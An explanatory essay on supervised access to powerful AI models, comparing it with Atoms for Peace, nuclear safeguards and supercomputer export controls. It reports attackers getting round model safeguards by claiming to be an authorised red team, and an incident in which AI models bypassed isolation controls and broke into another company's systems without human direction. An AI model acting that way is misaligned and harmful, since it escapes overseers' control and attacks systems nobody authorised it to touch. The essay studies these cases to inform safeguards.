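# Supervised access to powerful AI: sharing the benefits while limiting misuse

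## What is supervised access, and what problem does it address?

Under supervised access, the owner of a powerful technology lets chosen users work with it on certain conditions, monitors what they do, and can withdraw permission. Governments and firms have used this approach for technologies that can do great good and great harm. The United States shared civil nuclear technology on conditions under its Atoms for Peace programme in the 1950s, and AI companies now share some of their most capable models in a similar way. Writers on AI also call this structured, managed or trusted access.

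Supervised access addresses the problem that the same AI capability can help both defenders and attackers. Suppose an AI model reads a bank's code and finds a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use. The bank's engineers can then write a patch, a change that fixes the flaw. But a thief with the same model can find the same flaw and use it to steal money.

In April 2026, the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find software vulnerabilities. *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws* (Kobie, 2026) reported that the bank took on 1,000 outside contractors, on top of 3,000 staff, to work through flaws found by Mythos and other models. The bank's chief executive did not specify how critical the flaws were, according to Cybernews' *Bank of America hires 1,000 contractors to fix flaws found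 by Mythos*, so these figures measure the workload rather than the danger removed. Banks have particular reason to worry because they run decades-old software alongside new tools, and many buy from the same vendors, so one flaw can expose many banks at once, as experts warned in iTnews' *AI-boosted hacks with Anthropic’s Mythos could have dire consequences for banks*.

The security start-up Straiker says a hacking group called CyberCartel used AI agents (models that carry out many steps with little human help) to automate attacks on more than 400 Latin American financial targets, as reported in The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks*. The figure counts targets, not break-ins, and nobody has independently verified the findings across all of them, according to Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks*. The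 group does not appear to have used Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks*, so the episode is not evidence that the restrictions on that model failed.

People found and fixed software flaws long before AI. A bank security specialist, quoted anonymously in Computer Weekly's *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic AI model*, argued that AI speeds this up, so attackers with access to a model could exploit flaws before the software's owners can fix them. If that is right, the order in which people get the model matters nearly as much as who gets it.

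Such a capability is called dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge, tool or material can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Misuse is harmful use by a person, whether deliberate or careless. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, as Mythos Preview was in April 2026. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, are available for anyone to download, so its developer cannot supervise or withdraw its use.

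### Lending the tool and keeping the file

Much of the current thinking goes back to Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). He wrote it when AI researchers were debating "publication norms", or which code, models and findings a laboratory should publish and which it should hold back. He thought that question too narrow. A trained model is both a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that they can use. A developer can let people use the model without giving them the file, and can limit what they do with it.

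Shevlane argues against relying on partial publication because know-how does not divide neatly into safe and unsafe portions. A government can reveal how many warheads it has and conceal other facts, but no amount of information about a weapon's design, or of working code, lets a reader achieve only good ends. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could then either get nothing from it or find substitute code online and get everything. Developers also cannot take back what they have published, and the people who received it can pass it on.

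Shevlane defines structured access as a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system, which requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, through either the software or the procedures around it. For example, a developer who does not want a language model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or could vet applicants and reject those who want it for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls protect these restrictions by stopping the user from retraining them away or building an unrestricted copy. Shevlane argues that both are needed because AI is dual-use "on two levels": people can use a system directly for harm, and they can also modify a system designed only for good purposes so that it serves harmful ones.

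Both sorts of control work best when the model stays on the developer's servers. Shevlane describes ways to protect a copy that runs on the user's own machine, but he calls this approach "an uphill struggle". Engineers can encrypt the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key, or make the model so sensitive to changes that further training ruins it. With the model on a server, the developer could still vet and carry out modifications on a user's behalf, or run a researcher's analysis tool on the model and send back the results.

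None of this is unique to AI, and Shevlane does not claim otherwise. Laboratories that print DNA to order must screen customers' orders, because the same service can be used for medical research or to make a weapon.

He also responds to the complaint that his scheme centralises power in AI developers, who have a commercial interest in selling access. He says governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He doubts, too, that distributing software distributes power in the sense people usually mean, since someone who downloads a model can use it as they like but gets no say over how anyone else uses it.

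### The range of release choices

Shevlane argued for one way of deploying AI. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, laid out the whole range. Irene Solaiman works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to use, and she sorted five years of releases into six levels:

- fully closed
- gradual or staged release
- hosted access, through a website or app
- access through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which other people's programs send queries to the model
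- downloadable
- fully open, with training data and all other components included

As access to a system becomes more open, outsiders can audit and study it more easily, but the developer has more difficulty controlling risks. Solaiman gives more weight than Shevlane does to concentrated power as a drawback of restricting access. She also treats gating, the selection of users, as a separate decision that a developer can combine with hosting, an API or a download. This matters because a developer has very different powers after selecting users for a hosted model than after selecting them for a download.

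For following what a developer can still do after each choice, a slightly different division is handier.

| Choice | What the developer can observe | What it can change | What it can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the system | No use takes place | Everything | Nobody has access to lose |
| Internal use only | All use on its own machines, if it looks | The model, its safeguards and staff permissions | Any employee's access, or the model itself |
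| Vetted users, on the developer's servers | Each approved user's queries | Rules, limits and safeguards, user by user | One user's access, or everyone's |
| Public service with model safeguards | Queries from accounts whose owners it may barely know | Rules, limits and safeguards for everyone | An account, or a capability |
| Downloadable weights | Downloads at most, not use | Later versions only | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

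Withholding a system from all use prevents misuse as long as the model file stays secure, but it also forgoes the benefits. Solaiman's "fully closed" level covers both withheld systems and those the developer uses internally. In both cases, outsiders may not know the system exists, and if they do, they learn only what the developer chooses to show. The risks differ, however, because a system in internal use is running and can do damage.

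Anthropic gave selected, vetted organisations access to Mythos Preview through a scheme called Project Glasswing. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log each query and close an account within minutes. But it cannot fully see who is using the model, because approved users can share their credentials or their screens, as Solaiman notes. Even users who keep their word can send a model enough queries to train an imitation on its answers, which is one reason for developers to set quotas. The model's weights can also leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

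Restricting who can download a model is a much weaker measure than supervised access. It adds an obstacle, but Solaiman considers it unreliable as a technical mechanism, since researchers share models within their own circles and the developer can't shut off access to a downloaded copy.

With a public service, the developer knows far less about its users, so it relies more on model safeguards, the trained refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with prohibited tasks. These safeguards have improved but were still far from secure in November 2025, when an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about half when they had ten attempts. CyberCartel reportedly used a simple method, telling the models that it was an authorised red team (a team that simulates attacks to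 test a client's defences).

Once people can download a model's weights, they can remove its filters, and the developer has no record of what they do next. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the safety report's 2026 edition, reports that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace. Hardware is still a partial barrier, because the largest models do not run on ordinary computers. Open release also has benefits, such as independent research, that can outweigh the loss of control.

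Developers can easily widen access, but they can't easily narrow it again. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, looking for harms between stages, and it could have stopped at any point. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't take them back. Competitors also limit how long a restriction is useful. The November 2025 update put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so if one company restricts a capability today, another may offer it as a free download a year later.

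### The parts of a programme

Of these choices, vetted use on the developer's servers is supervised access in the full sense. Anyone running such a programme must decide whom to admit, what users may do, how to check them, how to monitor their use, and how to respond to a breach. OpenAI's 2020 release of GPT-3, Shevlane's main example, had an early version of all five.

OpenAI gave only approved users access to GPT-3. It considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and disallowed others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. Programmes today often divide permissions into access tiers, each with its own entry requirements, permitted uses and controls. Vetting means finding out who applicants are, what work they do and how good their security is. Much of the vetting for GPT-3 concerned the applications that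 outside developers wanted to build. A chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably pass, while an open-ended one would not. Monitoring then let OpenAI notice if the mathematics chatbot began answering questions on other subjects. After a breach, OpenAI could block the user and also tighten the rules for everyone else.

When one part of supervised access is weak, the other parts have to compensate, as the CyberCartel case illustrates. A public service has to judge the claim "we are an authorised red team" from the text of the conversation, whereas a vetting officer can ask for the client's name and telephone the client. Even good vetting would not have been enough, because the attackers reportedly reached Claude through a compromised credential. A programme therefore has to ask about an applicant's own security as well as their intentions. Anthropic revoked the credential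 after the misuse was discovered, but when one company's model refused a request, the group tried another's, and no company can revoke access to its competitors' products.

### Misuse, public benefit and the system's own conduct

When people talk about making AI access safe, they often conflate three aims: preventing users from doing harm, directing the AI's capability toward public benefit, and keeping the system itself from acting outside its instructions.

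Preventing misuse and directing use toward benefit can require different measures. A public chatbot that refuses every question about breaking into software hinders thieves, but it also turns away a bank's engineer. A programme built for benefit has to identify people who will use the capability well and get it to them early. Its success also depends on what they do afterwards. Finding a flaw protects no one until it is patched, and turning findings into repairs takes labour, including that of Bank of America's 1,000 contractors.

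Harmful conduct by an AI system itself is a different problem from misuse by people. In July 2026, during internal security tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI models bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI described "dangerous actions that no human directed", traced them mainly to a research model it had never intended to release, and promised tighter isolation and closer monitoring of its models' reasoning.

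A better list of approved users would have made no difference there, because no outside user was involved. Access programmes mainly address misuse and the sharing of benefits, because their controls apply to people, such as vetting applicants and closing accounts. Logs used to detect dishonest customers may also reveal an agent that has gone beyond its task, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can shut it down. But even if a programme admits an honest bank with a proper purpose and sound security, the bank's agent may still attack a system that nobody asked it to touch.

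## What did Atoms for Peace trade, and did it spread nuclear weapons?

Governments have supervised access to civil nuclear technology for about seventy years, long enough to see what most recipients did with it. The United States led this effort, though it had at first kept the technology almost entirely secret.

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the useful part. Enrichment plants raise that share to between 3% and 5% for most power reactors and to around 90% for weapons. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20% or above. Plutonium builds up in uranium fuel as a reactor runs, and a reprocessing plant can chemically separate it from the spent fuel. So a country that can enrich or recycle its own reactor fuel can also make the core of a bomb.

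### Secrecy and the Baruch Plan

In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which made nearly all nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it. American officials could no longer share it even with Britain and Canada, whose scientists had worked on the wartime bomb.

Few of the people involved thought secrecy would last. In March 1946 a government committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that bombs and peaceful energy depended on "the same industry and same technology". The political scientist Miller quotes this line in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), where "proliferation" means the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. The committee doubted that inspectors could police dangerous plants run by individual nations, so it proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run the enrichment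 and reprocessing plants. Nations would keep the safer work, such as small research reactors.

The financier Bernard Baruch took a version of this to the United Nations in June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators that no Security Council veto could block, and he said the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. A UN commission approved the plan 10–0 that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never put into effect.

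Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Carl Robichaud, who directs grants on nuclear risk, argues in Asterisk that neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat. He cites the Soviet negotiator Andrei Gromyko, who wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the episode for lessons about other technologies and concluded that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but that the support may be "tenuous and cynical", according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*.

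Secrecy delayed the spread of nuclear weapons less than its supporters expected. In 1949 American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953, and in 1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, and Britain followed in 1952.

### Eisenhower's offer

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower said that the American monopoly was over and that knowledge of the bomb would eventually reach other countries, "possibly all others". He proposed that governments with nuclear material contribute some of it to an international agency. The agency would guard the material and distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity, above all in "power-starved" parts of the world. Baruch had wanted controls in place first, but Eisenhower said governments could begin at once with small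 contributions and leave worldwide inspection for later.

He also presented the bank as a step towards disarmament, since uranium used in a hospital's reactor would not be available for warheads. It did little for disarmament, because American weapons plants were expanding in those years and made far more fissile material than anyone proposed to deposit.

Eisenhower had other motives besides generosity. Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that he also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable despite its risks, draw public attention away from its military uses, and shape the emerging world order. By 1955 the Soviet Union was also promising reactors to China and its allies in Eastern Europe. A country that bought an American reactor would send its students to America and get its fuel there.

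Officials in Washington understood and valued this dependence. In a 1957 report quoted by Miller, the National Security Council argued that American leadership in peaceful uses of nuclear energy would help win acceptance for controls against diversion to weapons. A 1974 government study listed "dependence on external supply" as one way to keep influence over foreign programmes.

### The terms of the trade

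Congress first had to loosen the secrecy law, which it did in 1954. The United States then signed agreements country by country, starting with Turkey in 1955. Under the standard early agreement, it leased the partner up to 6 kg of uranium-235 as fuel for a research reactor, which is small and makes neutrons for experiments and medical isotopes rather than electricity. This was too little uranium-235 for a bomb, and the fuel was enriched to no more than 20%, too low for one. The United States also offered to pay half the reactor's cost, up to $350,000, and trained foreign engineers at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The partner promised to use this help only for peaceful purposes, keep records, admit American inspectors and return the spent fuel.

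Other suppliers made similar deals. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, compiled more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civil nuclear cooperation that governments signed between 1950 and 2000. Over time, suppliers loosened their terms on fuel. Researchers wanted stronger neutron beams, so suppliers began supplying research reactors with fuel at or near weapons grade.

The international agency opened in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA. On paper, its Statute sets up a complete system of supervised access. It requires the agency to promote nuclear energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. Inspectors may examine the design of a plant the agency assists, check its operating records and visit at any time. If a state cheats, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council, stop the help and call for the return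 of materials and equipment.

In practice the agency had little to withdraw, because Eisenhower's bank never came about. Suppliers preferred to deal with their customers directly. The agency could also inspect only the projects it had assisted and those that governments chose to submit for inspection. India's negotiators had opposed even these inspections, arguing that they would constrain the countries that needed help but not the nuclear-weapon states.

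The Non-Proliferation Treaty, signed from 1968 and in force from 1970, extended the exchange to all its parties. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. Under Article III, they accept IAEA inspection of all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, and no party may export nuclear material or specialised equipment to them without such inspection. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. The states that already had weapons promised to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, and a co-author call the underlying idea a "grand bargain". Some writers now want to copy it for AI.

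The early treaty, which Robichaud compares to a white picket fence, had two weaknesses. First, most of the countries that worried people did not join at first: France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil. Second, Article IV does not exclude enrichment or reprocessing, so a state can come very close to a weapon without breaking the treaty, then leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its departure in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

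Röhrlich argues that such gaps arose because governments adopted the controls they could agree on, which were seldom the most foolproof ones. Most proliferation crises, she writes, centered on disagreement over where peaceful use ends.

### How inspectors look for missing material

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections used to check whether anyone has diverted civil nuclear material to weapons. The accounting is much like a shop's stocktaking.

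An imaginary plant handles plutonium as powder and liquid. It holds 50 kg on 1 January. During the year it receives 200 kg and ships out 190 kg, so it should hold 60 kg on 31 December. The staff stop work, clean out the equipment, weigh and sample everything, and find 57 kg.

*Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

*50 + 200 − 190 − 57 = 3 kg*

The gap in plutonium accounts is hardly ever zero at a plant like this, even without theft, because some material sticks to pipes and every scale and chemical test has an error. Suppose the errors together have a standard deviation of 2 kg, or 1% of what passed through the plant. An honest plant would then show a gap of 3 kg or more about one year in fifteen. If inspectors want to accuse an honest operator no more than one year in twenty, they should investigate only gaps above 3.3 kg. A thief would then have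 to take about 6.6 kg before the inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing.

Whether that is good enough depends on how much material a bomb takes. The IAEA sets a "significant quantity" at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. This is roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. The small plant passes because 6.6 kg is less than 8 kg, but the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

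Accounting for plutonium is harder at large plants. A large commercial reprocessing plant may handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If the errors are still 1%, the standard deviation is 80 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect only losses of about 264 kg or more, which is 33 significant quantities. An annual stocktaking is therefore nearly useless, so inspectors draw up balances far more often, install their own instruments, and monitor the doors and tanks with cameras and seals.

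Power reactors are much easier to inspect. Their fuel comes in large numbered assemblies, which an inspector can count, and a seal on the reactor lid shows whether anyone has opened it.

Detection also has to be fast, because a state that has prepared in secret might turn separated plutonium into a weapon within weeks. The IAEA aims to detect a loss of unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month. Even when it succeeds, it can only report the loss, and other governments have to act.

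### CIRUS and the Indian test

India got the bomb through a reactor that no international inspector had the right to visit. Canada agreed in 1956 to supply the research reactor, called CIRUS, near Bombay, and the United States sold India the heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. India promised both suppliers that it would use their help for peaceful purposes. The IAEA did not yet exist, and Canada accepted the promise without requiring international inspections.

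CIRUS, which started up in 1960, was well suited to making plutonium. It produced 40 megawatts of heat, and a reactor of this type makes about a gram of plutonium per megawatt per day. Running 250 days a year, it would make roughly 10 kg annually, which is more than a significant quantity. India built its own reprocessing plant nearby in the mid-1960s, drawing on chemistry that the United States had declassified for the Atoms for Peace conferences.

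Both suppliers saw the danger before the test. In 1971 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned his Indian counterpart, Indira Gandhi, that Canada would reconsider its cooperation if India used the reactor to develop an explosive. She called the case hypothetical and declined to discuss it. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. That description was more plausible then than it seems now, because the United States had spent years promoting nuclear blasts for digging harbours and canals, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has an article on sharing the benefits of peaceful explosions.

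Canada suspended its nuclear help within days and ended it in 1976. By then India had the CIRUS reactor, the reprocessing plant and a generation of trained engineers, and it ran the reactor until 2010. A supplier that ships fuel each year can stop shipping it, but the reactor Canada had supplied ran on natural uranium, which India could mine for itself.

### The repairs

The test frightened governments that had relied on pledges. A year later, the Central Intelligence Agency listed ten more countries with the means and motive to follow, as Robichaud recounts.

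Exporting countries acted first, and in 1974 a committee of them published a "trigger list" of items that members would sell only if the IAEA could inspect their use. The main exporters also began meeting as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to restrain their sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. During the 1970s Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all tried to buy such technology, saying it was for nuclear energy. According to Miller, the United States blocked each sale in whole or in part, or tightened its conditions.

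A country could still let inspectors into an imported reactor while building another that they couldn't inspect. In 1978 the United States began to require safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear facilities, wherever they came from. The suppliers' group adopted the rule in 1992. In 2008, at American urging, it exempted India, whose nuclear test had prompted the controls, allowing it to buy reactors without accepting full inspection.

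Supplying research reactors with near-weapons-grade fuel was a different sort of mistake, and the United States started a programme to undo it in 1978. Engineers convert a reactor by replacing its fuel with uranium enriched to just under 20%. The reactor still needs about the same amount of uranium-235, so if the old fuel was 93% enriched, the new fuel has to hold nearly five times as much uranium in the same space. Chemists had to develop denser fuels to do this. Operators have since converted or shut down more than 100 research reactors. The old fuel did pose a weapons risk. Iraq had highly enriched research reactor fuel that French and Soviet suppliers had provided and IAEA inspectors were checking. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it planned to extract the uranium and make a bomb before anyone could react, but the Gulf War interrupted the plan.

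Iraq also exposed a deeper problem, which is that a material balance can't reveal material a state never declared. Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let inspectors visit its declared sites while it worked on enrichment at undeclared ones. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, under which a state must also report activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, often 24 hours, and can wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to clean away. The protocol is voluntary, and a state that is hiding nuclear work has little reason to join. About 140 states have brought it into force, according to Robichaud.

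The last repair was a smaller version of Eisenhower's bank. Countries that want enrichment plants often argue that a foreign supplier might cut off their fuel for political reasons. In 2019 the IAEA opened a bank of low-enriched uranium at a metals plant in eastern Kazakhstan, with 90 tonnes, enough to fuel one large power reactor for about three years. A country can buy from it at market price if its supply has failed for reasons other than money or technical trouble and its nuclear safeguards record is in good order. The United States, the European Union, the investor Warren Buffett and others paid the $150 million cost. Some developing countries suspected that the bank was meant to talk them out of their rights under Article IV, but buyers do not have to give up enrichment. No country drew on the bank in its first five years. This may mean that the ordinary fuel market works well, or that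 fear of a cut-off was never the main reason countries wanted to enrich.

### What the statistics show

India is a single case, and political scientists who have studied larger samples of countries disagree about whether civil nuclear help generally led to weapons.

Fuhrmann makes the broadest case against the bargain. Using the 2,000 agreements, he found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to finish them, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of help that suppliers thought harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors. In his view, "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

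In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) studied a narrower kind of help, the sensitive transfer of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. He found that these transfers were an important factor in which states go on to build weapons. In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), he gives the example of France, which provided Israel with sensitive help from 1959 to 1965. Israel, which has never had a nuclear power station, had probably built its first weapon by 1967.

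In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the technical cooperation projects that the IAEA runs for its members. According to Miller's summary, states that received help with the fuel cycle, the chain of steps from uranium ore to spent fuel, were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. This finding raises a concern about the treaty, because Article IV encourages this kind of help.

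Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2010) contains four scholars' responses to Fuhrmann and his reply. Kroenig's and Fuhrmann's findings point to different policies. Suppliers can keep training physicists and refuse only to sell reprocessing plants and the like if sensitive technology is what spreads weapons, as Kroenig found, but they would have to cut back the whole trade if all nuclear help contributes, as Fuhrmann found.

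Miller then asked about nuclear energy itself. He left research reactors out and counted a country as having an energy programme if it had a power reactor running or, on a wider definition, under construction. His data have one entry per country per year from 1954 to 2000. These are his main simple comparisons:

| Outcome | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year (reactor running) | 0.17% | 0.25% |
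| The same (reactor running or under construction) | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Share of weapons programmes that produced a bomb, 1954 to 2017 | 44% | 37.5% |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated the weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Chance of US sanctions in a given year of seeking weapons | 29% | 8.9% |

The first two rows point in opposite directions because there are so few cases. Converted to counts, they cover about fifteen starts of weapons programmes in almost half a century. One was in a country with a running power reactor, and four were in countries with a reactor either running or under construction. Classifying one or two cases differently would change the picture.

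Countries with power reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which could make them more likely to build bombs with or without reactors. Miller ran nine regressions, some adjusting for wealth and industry and others for threats, alliances and type of government. Energy programmes were associated with a lower chance of seeking weapons in seven of the nine, but the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero in any of them. On his widest definition, after adjusting for wealth and industry, a country with an energy programme had 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year. The odds were seven times higher for a country with an industrial base than for one without. The evidence on whether energy programmes help countries succeed in getting a bomb is weaker still, because it covers only seventeen weapons programmes. Countries with energy programmes succeeded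 44% of the time, against 37.5% for those without. If North Korea counts as having had an energy programme, which is arguable, the figures become 50% and 28.5%.

Miller admits that his tests have limited power. Even a doubling of the risk would be hard to detect with only fifteen events, so finding no significant effect doesn't rule one out. Having so few events is also a reason to be cautious about the positive findings, especially since researchers have, by Miller's count, identified more than thirty supposedly significant predictors of proliferation.

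The order of events supports his argument more than the regressions do. He lists 28 countries that had an energy programme and never pursued weapons, including Japan, Finland and both Germanys. Only five countries started an energy programme before seeking weapons: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Of these, only Argentina had a working power reactor at the time, and historians dispute whether it wanted a bomb.

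### Why energy programmes might hold states back

A power station teaches skills and produces plutonium, so Miller has to explain why it doesn't lead to more bombs. He gives two reasons.

One is the attention that an energy programme attracts and the pressure that follows, which he tests with the figures in the bottom two rows of the table. Foreign firms, fuel deliveries and inspectors all let outsiders see what a country is doing, so a state that wants to hide a weapons programme may do better without a power station. Iraq did most of its later work in secret. In 1983 the CIA saw no weapons programme there, and judged that Iraq would need a foreign reactor to get a bomb by the 1990s. But American analysts were not much more accurate about countries with energy programmes. They overestimated those countries' weapons programmes 48% of the time, against 15% for countries without energy programmes,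 so a reactor seems to have made them more suspicious rather than better informed. The sample also contains only assessments that the government has chosen to declassify.

The other reason is dependence, which he supports with the histories of a few countries. Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which run on enriched uranium, and few countries make the fuel. A state caught seeking nuclear weapons may therefore lose its electricity. When the United States pressed Taiwan over its nuclear work in 1977, most officials at a Taiwanese government meeting said they had to accept the demands, because nuclear plants would soon supply half the island's electricity and America controlled the fuel. The United States threatened South Korea with a similar cut-off, and Canada threatened to withhold reactors. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. They also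 depended on American troops or protection, as Miller acknowledges, so these cases are a weak test of his argument.

Dependence on foreign suppliers did not prevent weapons programmes everywhere. France chose reactors that ran without imported fuel and used them for both electricity and weapons plutonium. South Africa justified an enrichment plant as part of its energy programme and made bomb material there. It faced sanctions, but its leaders believed these were partly about apartheid and would continue whatever they did about the bomb. India and Pakistan also faced sanctions in the late 1970s, but the United States waived them when it needed the two countries for other purposes.

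### The selection problem

All these studies compare countries that received help with countries that did not, but countries did not receive help at random. A government that wants the option of building a bomb has good reason to ask for a research reactor and training courses. It would then appear in the data as a recipient that later sought weapons, even if the help made no difference.

A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Imagine 100 countries, ten of which secretly want a bomb. Eight of those ten sign civil nuclear agreements, as do 32 of the other 90. Half of the countries that want a bomb start a weapons programme, whether or not they get help, and no others do. Of the 40 countries that signed, four start a programme, or 10%. Of the 60 that did not, one does, or 1.7%. Help appears to multiply the risk by six, even though it has no effect in this example.

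Sweden intended to make weapons material before it received American help, and its planners designed the energy programme of the late 1940s partly to produce plutonium for weapons. The programme then came to rely on American heavy water and later on American enriched fuel, and the conditions attached to these supplies helped to keep Sweden from building a bomb. A data set that recorded only the agreement and the later interest in weapons would make it look as if American help had encouraged that interest.

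Suppliers also choose whom to help. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, used the same agreements to study why governments offer civil nuclear help, and found very little support for the idea that concern about proliferation guides them. He argues that they act strategically, helping their allies and the enemies of their enemies. On this view, countries with dangerous neighbours are attractive partners, and they are also the most likely to want a bomb, so civil help can appear to spread weapons more than it does. The bias can run the other way if suppliers refuse the most suspicious applicants, because help then appears safer than it is.

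Researchers can adjust for rivalries, alliances and wealth, and can check that the help came before the weapons programme, but they can't measure what a government privately wanted when it signed. The detailed histories therefore deserve at least as much weight here as the regressions.

### What the record supports

Fuhrmann studied nuclear agreements and Miller studied power reactors, so their findings conflict less than their titles suggest. CIRUS was a research reactor, so Miller's data do not count it as an energy programme. Most of what Atoms for Peace gave away in its first decade was research reactors, training and information. Miller also points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. The association Fuhrmann found between agreements and weapons could therefore hold even if power stations themselves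 did not contribute to the spread of weapons.

The evidence for danger is strongest where a country received the means to make bomb material and nobody could check or stop what it did next. Israel got a reactor and reprocessing help from France, and India got CIRUS. In both cases, the path from the foreign help to the weapon can be traced directly, without relying on a regression. The evidence is weakest for light-water power reactors that run on imported fuel under inspection. They may add some risk, which is consistent with Miller's figure of 40% higher odds, but dozens of countries have run them without seeking a bomb.

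Atoms for Peace as a whole is harder to judge. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. The programme can't be the only reason, since American and Soviet security guarantees, sanctions and a growing revulsion against the weapons also held governments back. Robichaud suspects that the revulsion mattered most. No one can know how many countries would have tried to build the weapons if the United States had kept its nuclear knowledge secret, though secrecy had already failed to stop the Soviet Union and Britain by 1953.

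The promised benefits arrived unevenly. Thirty-one countries had operating nuclear power stations when Miller wrote, and most of them were already industrialised. In Africa, where electricity shortages were among the worst in the world, the only country with nuclear power was South Africa, which had built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them.

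## How were supercomputers, encryption and satellite navigation shared under restrictions?

Canada could not monitor how India used the CIRUS reactor or shut it down. When India asked to buy an American supercomputer in the mid-1980s, the United States tried to keep the ability to do both with the computer. In the following years, the United States also gave civilians everywhere a deliberately inaccurate version of satellite navigation, and let American firms sell encryption abroad only if it was weak enough to break.

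### A weather computer under guard

Supercomputers were the fastest computers of their day, and the same machine could forecast the weather or help design a nuclear weapon. Cray Research, an American company, introduced its first supercomputer in the mid-1970s. Japanese firms caught up in the early 1980s, and in 1984 the US and Japanese governments agreed to coordinate sales to other countries. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, judges that the system worked until the middle or end of the 1980s. The machines were few and large, and customers needed the manufacturer's support long after delivery, so a country could hardly get one in secret or run it alone.

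India wanted to buy an American supercomputer to predict the monsoon. It could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. Less powerful machines took more than 150 hours, by which time over six of the ten days had passed. American officials worried that India would use the computer for weapons or that its technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier. They had wanted Americans to operate it and make surprise inspections. India objected that this infringed its sovereignty, and by December 1986 the United States had reportedly dropped both demands.

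The United States would not approve the sale of the two-processor Cray XMP-24 that India had asked for, so in October 1987 India settled for the one-processor XMP-14 at $20 million (Los Angeles Times, *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*). A minister told India's upper house, the Rajya Sabha (1987), that the smaller machine met the country's needs and used identical processors. The weather centre in Delhi, NCMRWF, dedicated it to the nation on 25 March 1989, more than two years after an earlier tentative deal.

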